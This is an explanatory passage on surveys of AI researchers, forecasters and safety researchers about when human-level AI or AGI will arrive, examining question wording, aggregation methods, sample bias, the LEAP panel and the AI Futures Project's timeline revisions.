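The 50% date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and two other surveys from that period gave almost the same date. In Toby Walsh's 2017 survey, the median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS) and ICML conferences, and 524 took part. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

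The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues asked about an easier target. Their definition required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while HLMI requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task. If respondents had paid close attention to the definitions, the 2019 date should have been noticeably earlier.

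The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey added four publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the new venues don't explain the change. The change is also too large to be chance, at least among respondents who answered the fixed-probability form, the group in which Grace and colleagues tested it.

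Respondents seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their view of any one task. They also estimated when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. The 10% date for HLMI moved only two years earlier, and was still later than in 2016.

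The team also asked a version of Robin Hanson's question about past progress. Respondents estimated how far their own area had come since they started working in it. Assuming a constant pace, the median projection in 2023 was human-level performance in that area after 19 years, whereas Hanson had arrived at a century or more. Sixty per cent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said it had been slower.

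The 2047 date was fairly close to other forecasts. Grace and colleagues list medians of 2039 for Metaculus in 2023, 2043 for the forecasting team Samotsvety, and 2040 for Ajeya Cotra, who studied timelines for Open Philanthropy. The comparison is rough because some of these forecasts concern transformative AI rather than HLMI, but it suggests that by 2023 typical AI researchers' forecasts were within about a decade of those made by people who had studied the subject closely.

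Researchers expected much the same to follow HLMI as the most-cited scientists in Müller and Bostrom's poll had. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The most-cited scientists had given 5% and 50%.

### The effect of the wording

In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probability form put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while those given the fixed-year form put it at 2057. The team assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. The published date of 2047 combines their answers.

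The difference appears even before curves are fitted to the answers. Half of the respondents asked to name the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving chose one within 20 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%.

The same thing happened with every milestone. For the job of retail salesperson, about 85% of those who named a year by which the milestone had a 50% chance of being reached chose 2043 or earlier. When the team asked other people how likely it was by 2043, their median answer was only 50%. Grace and colleagues had found this pattern in their pilot studies for the 2016 survey, and psychologists had documented it in other kinds of forecasting.

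The two forms of the question gave dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between surveys. But the wording can't have caused that move, because both surveys used both forms. Even the fixed-year group in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. The survey is therefore better for detecting changes of opinion than for predicting a date.

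### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The largest inconsistency is between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour, which ought to arrive at about the same time. The combined 2023 forecast puts full automation 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was wider in 2016 and 2022.

The gap between HLMI and full automation also appears in the median answers, so the method of combining answers didn't create it. On the fixed-probability form, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years and of full automation within 70. On the fixed-year form, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

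However, the exact date of 2116 depends heavily on the method. The median answers to the fixed-year questions on full automation were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve fitted to those three answers reaches 50% after roughly 150 years. Someone who gave those answers would have given no forecast for any date after 2073, so the last 100 years of that estimate would come only from the shape of the curve.

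Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that no major disruption would interrupt science. This could account for the late 50% date for full automation, but only if respondents were extremely pessimistic about such disruptions. The HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110. If respondents gave a 37.5% chance to an early and permanent collapse of science, the overall chance of HLMI by 2110 would fall to 50%, close to the result for full automation. But the chance of full automation should then reach 20% by about 2037, and in Adamczewski's calculation it doesn't reach 20% until 2051.

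Another explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not.

In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task within 30 years, but put the automation of AI research 109 years away. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. These answers are inconsistent, because AI research is one of the tasks people do and so can't be automated later than all of them. When the 2023 survey asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, more people named one in computing or mathematics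 than in any other category. Respondents may have found it hard to imagine a machine replacing them.

The forecasts for individual tasks fit the earlier date, for HLMI, better than the later one, for full automation. The hardest of the 39 tasks in 2023 was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do it within 27 years. That is more than 60 years before their date for full automation. It is also slightly later than their date for HLMI, although HLMI should have come last.

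The gap between AI scientists and other groups depends heavily on the question asked. AI scientists' forecasts differed from those of practised forecasters by less than a decade on the HLMI question, but were about 70 years later on full automation. In *2022 ai expert survey results*, AI Impacts described its headline figure as "biasedly not including" the answers on full automation, which had been much later in 2016. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey mention the HLMI date far more often than the full automation date.

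### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the published dates depend on the team's choices. He replaced the gamma curve with a flexible one that passes through all three of a person's points. He also combined the two questions into one forecast and, for each year, used the median probability across respondents instead of the average.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
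|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, average of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His code gives 2110 for full automation where Grace and colleagues have 2116.

The type of curve made very little difference to the group result, but fitting a curve badly distorted some people's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

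Averaging had a much larger effect, because a minority with extreme views can move the average far from the median. For the early decades, most respondents thought full automation very unlikely, but a few gave it high probabilities, which raised the average above the median. For later centuries, most respondents thought it nearly certain, but a minority gave it almost no chance, which kept the average below 80% until 2843.

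The median, however, ignores how extreme the minority's answers are. Adamczewski also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose two people give 1% and 10%. If the lower answer drops to 0.1%, their ordinary average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the probability given by the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. He couldn't use this method because many fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such curve forces the whole result to 0% or 100%. Averaging the years people gave would be worse still, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years.

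Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average, and only moderate confidence that the two questions should be combined. His date of 2073 is therefore a reasonable alternative to 2047 rather than a correction.

He is much more confident that any summary should show how much respondents disagree. In his combined analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Most answers about full automation by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% or 100%, so an average in between describes hardly any respondents. Respondents did not seem aware of how much they disagreed. When the survey asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

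### Where respondents had studied

In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia collectively forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, by 2046, while those who took theirs in North America forecast the same chance within 74 years, by 2090. The two largest national groups were similarly far apart, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many of the respondents from Asia were working elsewhere by then, so the difference isn't simply one between research communities.

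No other characteristic that Grace and colleagues examined had a comparable effect. The most senior and most junior researchers gave about the same dates, and so did the most-cited and least-cited. The 44-year gap between Asia and North America is also far larger than the ten-year gap between AGI researchers and the most-cited scientists in Müller and Bostrom's poll. A poll could easily produce a ten-year gap just by drawing its groups from different countries.

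The regional difference was smaller for jobs that respondents expected machines to take over soon. Both groups thought truck driving was ten or eleven years from automation. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents. This isn't quite the same comparison as in 2016, but it suggests that the groups had moved closer together.

### The people who did not answer

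About 85% of the researchers the team contacted in 2023 did not take part. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Critics have focused mainly on the questions about human extinction, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but the same problem could affect the forecast dates.

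The team took more care over this than earlier pollsters had. It described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", offered respondents $50, and sent many reminders. Replying to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal or good for a survey of this size. She cites a review of 199 surveys that would predict a rate of about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations.

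In 2023, 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so the later questions can't have driven many away. Only 73% finished in 2022, which makes that round's results less reliable.

In 2016 the team also looked up 399 researchers who had not replied and found that they differed only slightly from those who had in seniority, citations, sex and country of origin. In 2023, women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely. Since people from Asia expect HLMI sooner, a representative sample would probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

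Demographic checks can't show whether people declined to take part because of their opinions, as Hubert Dreyfus did when he refused to answer Müller and Bostrom. In 2024 the team provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such surveys to have, such as support for slowing AI down.

Enthusiasts may also have been overrepresented among respondents. Grace thinks people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but are too few to matter much. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Even if all of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, the others would still have given it a 46% chance on average, so leaving the enthusiasts out would change the date by only a few years.

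Some readers suspected that the organisers' names attracted respondents who already shared their concerns. In 2022 Grace had sent some invitations with various combinations of the names and logos of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none. The response rate didn't vary systematically. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, and that the team could do more, such as paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents give different answers.

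### Other surveys of researchers

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a survey whose results looked much more sceptical. He asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), mostly senior scientists, when superintelligence as Bostrom defined it would arrive. Eighty of the 193 fellows replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never".

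Etzioni was arguing against Bostrom, but his result is compatible with the other surveys. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI, and someone who expected HLMI in 2061 would also have had to tick "more than 25 years". His form didn't distinguish people who expected superintelligence in 30 years from those who expected it in 500.

Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50. Respondents evidently expected the step from 90% to 99% to take another 25 years, which may partly explain why strict definitions produce such late dates. Respondents at the conference on human-level AI, which included that year's AGI conference, gave earlier dates than those at the other two.

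In March 2025, an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey in which 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about method, not timing, though news reports often present the result as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who thinks AGI requires another idea may still expect someone to find it soon.

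The largest recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on attitudes. It collected the opinions of more than 4,000 AI researchers to see whether the public debate represented them. Its response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts, so its size does not mean that its sampling was better.

Sandle's news report *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can hold that view whatever date they expect human-level AI to arrive. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% preferred a slower rate while 39% preferred a faster one. The two surveys worded their questions differently,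 so the results don't establish how much opinion has changed.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most expected AI to progress from assisting with AI research to doing it independently, but they disagreed about how long this would take and what would follow. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

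AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the evidence in April 2026, they still cited AI researchers' October 2023 forecast of 2047.

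## A standing panel of experts and superforecasters, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute sends the same people five or six questions about AI roughly every month and plans to continue for at least three years.

### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three survey waves. The group includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Earlier surveys mostly sampled authors of conference papers, whereas LEAP recruits people a policy-maker might consult. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,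 Meta or Nvidia.

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence research agency's tournament on world politics. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90.

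In the first three waves, experts generally expected more from AI than the public did. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed, they usually expected less progress.

The four kinds of expert also gave similar answers, although economists have a reputation for doubting AI and company employees for overrating it. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. But the groups were small enough that these comparisons could have missed modest differences, and many of the questions were about narrower topics than AGI, such as electricity use and drug discovery.

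Like many surveys, the panel is skewed by who chose to take part. The institute's recruitment lists held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people had completed a survey. Others joined on the recommendation of someone already invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of respondents. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the target group and 8% of respondents.

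Murphy and colleagues therefore gave each answer a weight that roughly restored the original proportions, and the main results hardly changed. So the surplus of effective altruists doesn't seem to have affected the forecasts much. But weighting can't correct the results if the company employees who answered think differently from those who didn't.

### What asking the same people adds

When the date in Grace's surveys moved from 2060 to 2047, readers could not tell how many people had changed their minds, because each round drew a new sample. A panel can show this because it questions the same people each time, as long as they stay. The number of experts who completed the panel's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third.

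LEAP also mixes questions that come due within months with questions about 2040 or later, and sets out in advance how it will settle each one. The institute can then see whether the people who were right about the near future expect AGI sooner or later than the rest. This will help only if short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament.

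### The dispute over the first wave's scenarios

In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would look most like this scenario and a 28% chance that it would look most like the slow one.

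Two critics pointed out online that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match, rather than how likely each scenario was. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. She should then expect an average share of 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%. If she reports the most likely share instead, she will write 10%, and if she misreads the question as asking for a probability, she will write 25%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. The published 23% probably mixes all three kinds of answer.

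The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert thinks will choose "rapid". It defended the question by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count votes and reward the forecasters who predicted them. It also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. That is fair, but the institute could have avoided the confusion and still relied on a vote count by asking for the probability that most panelists would choose "rapid".

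The critics also complained that the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no lower option. A co-author of the report replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" included anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

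Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, made a similar complaint about the fifth wave, which included a question on when AI would forecast better than people. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued that the institute's blog summary differed greatly from the full report.

### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, had clearer questions about AGI. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it would.

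The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at every kind of desk work. A footnote in its summary gives a different, higher standard, which is beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100. If the panel did agree, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

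The year 2050 is conditional, which means that it leaves out the futures in which the panel never agrees this century. To put them back, multiply each chance by 0.8:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. Anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' 50% date is therefore about seven years too early.

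This calculation is approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians of separate questions and may come from different people. For example, three panelists might give 40%, 80% and 100% for AGI before 2100. Their chances that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, might be 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. If the more confident panelists also expect AGI sooner, their overall chances by 2050 are 8%, 40% and 90%, and the median is also 40%. But if the first panelist gave the 50% and the second gave the 20%, the overall chances are 20%, 16% and 90%, and the median is 20%. Panelists who are more confident that AGI will arrive probably do expect it sooner, so 2057 is a reasonable estimate, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

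Panelists are also predicting when the panel will recognize that AGI has arrived. A panelist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040 but expects colleagues to take five years to recognize it should answer 2045. The institute has promised only three years of surveys, so any vote in 2050 is likely to be hypothetical.

Even so, 2057 is surprisingly late, because AI researchers in 2023 gave a combined date of 2047 for HLMI, which includes physical work and must cost less than human labour. The later date doesn't mean that experts became more pessimistic between 2023 and 2026, because the two surveys differed in other ways. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and the question didn't require a product on sale or a majority vote. Grace and colleagues also averaged the answers, whereas LEAP takes medians.

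### A day's programming by 2030, but AGI by 2050

Respondents in the same wave also forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task AI can handle. METR times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both this milestone and AGI, although they had tended to expect less progress in the first waves.

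The experts' two time-horizon forecasts imply a slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in late 2027. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what the experts expected for the end of the year.

If the horizon reaches eight hours only in 2030 and then doubles every seven months, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, after eight more doublings, or around 2035. The experts' conditional date for AGI is 15 years after that.

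Both forecasts could still be right. METR's tasks are all in software, where it is relatively easy to check whether a program works, and an 80% success rate might not be good enough for professional work. The panel's definition covers every desk occupation, so the slowest one to automate sets the date. An expert could reasonably expect AI to do a day's programming by 2030 and still to need decades to outperform the best negotiators or managers. That expert would have to believe that progress will slow down, or that ability in software will spread slowly to other work. The panel's dates show that many experts believe something like this, but not which of the two.

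Their record on programming tests suggests that they may be too cautious, at least about software. In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the institute asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

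### How the same people changed their minds

The eighth wave was also the first to repeat a question. In the summer of 2025, panelists had estimated how much AI would matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (of the century), agriculture at 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question both times.

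| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Because these are the same people, new recruits can't explain the rise. Sarma and colleagues hope a panel will help separate real changes of opinion from noise, and this comparison shows why that is difficult. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Random changes would move about as many people up as down, and these figures aren't far from that.

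The levels people thought most likely are clearer evidence, at least for superforecasters. Their most common choice was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. Among experts, the share who thought "century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%, though some of them may have chosen a higher level in 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute titled its summary *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the question it asked the panel more than once was about AI's impact. The summary doesn't include a previous panel forecast of when AGI will arrive, so it can't show whether panelists now expect AGI sooner.

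### The waves of summer 2026

The institute's summaries of the next two waves contain no new AGI date. Both waves asked panelists to assume slow or rapid progress by 2030 and forecast the consequences. The ninth wave, in May and June, dealt with risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance that a catastrophe involving AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid.

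In the ninth wave, panelists gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count under the question's rules because Anthropic had already released the models.

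The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July, was about AI's benefits. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert expected that advanced economies would then grow by 5% in 2050, more than double their recent rate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. METR lists 10% annual growth in world output as one economic definition of AGI, but the median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that even the advanced economies would grow that fast in 2050.

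## What AI safety researchers estimated in 2026

A group of leading AI safety researchers gave a median date of 2033 for the arrival of AGI. Two months later, the experts on the LEAP panel gave AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2057, even though their definition, unlike the researchers', did not include physical work.

AI safety researchers are the successors of the Friendly AI community, which began as one small institute and a forum and is now a profession with its own charities, university groups and teams inside AI companies. The February 2026 survey recorded what prominent members of the profession expected. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, revised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, and those revisions show what changed a few researchers' minds.

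### The Summit on Existential Security

The survey's respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters. The organisers asked when AI would be able to do more than 90% of 2025's job roles better and more cheaply than people. Fifty-nine people allowed the organisers to publish their answers.

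| | Year of 50% chance | Year of 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 59 | 48 |
| Median | 2033 | 2030 |
| Middle half of the answers | 2031–2036 | 2028–2031 |
| Earliest and latest | 2027 and 2045 | 2026 and 2040 |

The respondents agreed with one another far more than those in earlier polls did. The middle half of their estimates of the year by which AGI is 50% likely to arrive spans five years, compared with 40 in the Winter Intelligence poll of 2011, and nobody named a year after 2045. This agreement doesn't show how sure each respondent was, because the survey had no question about how late AGI might arrive.

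Several respondents said that physical jobs had pushed their dates later. One thought that more than a tenth of jobs, such as building, cutting hair and waiting tables, need something like a human body, so the 90% threshold depends on robots. Another would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. The disagreement with LEAP's experts is therefore probably larger than the gap between their dates.

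The median respondent also gave a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was only −0.25, so their AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

One critic complained that the organisers had mainly invited people from a single circle, centred on effective altruism and a few shared offices, asked them to read essays by its prominent members, polled them, and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another commenter listed five groups outside it, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and the people around MIRI. One attendee thought about half of the five were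 decently represented.

The organiser who replied accepted that an event about existential risk selects people who share certain beliefs. But he doubted that the essays had much influence, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them. He also thought the results showed a wide range of views.

His reply answers the objection about the essays better than the one about the invitations. The essays the critic singled out urged more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, so they could have influenced the survey's answers about priorities more than its dates. The choice of guests matters more for the dates, because people who expect AGI late are less likely to work on AI safety. The survey is reasonable evidence of what one influential circle believed, but it can't show what informed people believed in general, and it may even be a poor guide to opinion at MIRI.

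### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives separate dates for several stages of progress. Its forecasters think AI will take over AI research first, then other mental work, so they could expect the first stage in 2027 without expecting AGI that year.

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
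| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than people at almost everything |

The first two stages are defined by choices between extremes. A company could pass the Automated Coder stage and still employ engineers, because engineers and AI together are better than either alone. TED-AI is the group's definition of AGI. It is stricter than the summit's definition because it compares machines with the best experts, but looser because it leaves out physical work.

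### From "AI 2027" to the summer of 2026

The group became well known in April 2025 with "AI 2027", a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its median estimates were later, as in Legg's 2009 forecast. Many readers still took the title as a prediction.

The forecasts moved later over the following months and then earlier again. These are the medians for the Automated Coder:

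| | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The January dates came with a new mathematical model. It tracks *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the training methods. As AI takes over more of the research, the methods improve faster, which brings the next improvement sooner. To get a date from the model, the forecasters must decide how much effective compute it takes to train an Automated Coder.

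The forecasters first used METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. They chose the horizon it would need and calculated when AI would reach it. In January, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three years. He lowered this to one year in April because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also reports that he shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR revised its method and tested new models.

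A rough calculation shows how much those two changes matter. AI had reached 1.5 hours in April 2026, just over ten doublings short of a year of full-time work. At four months per doubling, it would get there in the autumn of 2029. With the January figures, it would need twelve doublings of 5.5 months each and get there in late 2031. Both dates are later than Kokotajlo's medians, so he must also have expected the doublings to speed up. The forecasters acknowledge that people disagree strongly about this speed-up and that it can change the result enormously.

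In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, after joining METR, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model released two and a half months before it. She didn't take the exact figure literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, also found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

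Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to commercial success. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some company researchers they respected still expected automated AI research even sooner than they did. The forecasters counted this as weak evidence, since many other researchers disagreed, but noted that they would have had good reason for doubt if nobody at the companies had held that view.

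By August they preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's three estimates for a simple version of the calculation:

- AI currently doubles engineers' speed, an uplift of 2.
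- The uplift minus 1 doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The first estimate, of the starting uplift, is the weakest. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, though it considered the result too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April survey. If the other two estimates are unchanged, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030 for a starting uplift of 1.04 and the autumn of 2027 for one of 4.

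The growth rate comes largely from the same staff surveys, in which the average estimate of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The forecasters suspected that employees overestimate the uplift, but argued that a constant bias would not change the doubling time much. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly out of deference to colleagues.

The group also tried extrapolating the AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging, but they were still far from certain. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead's ran from January 2027 to January 2050, with a median of January 2029.

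### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The group's next revision followed a report that METR published in November. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on staffing, computing power and models, including unreleased ones. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

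The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast instead.

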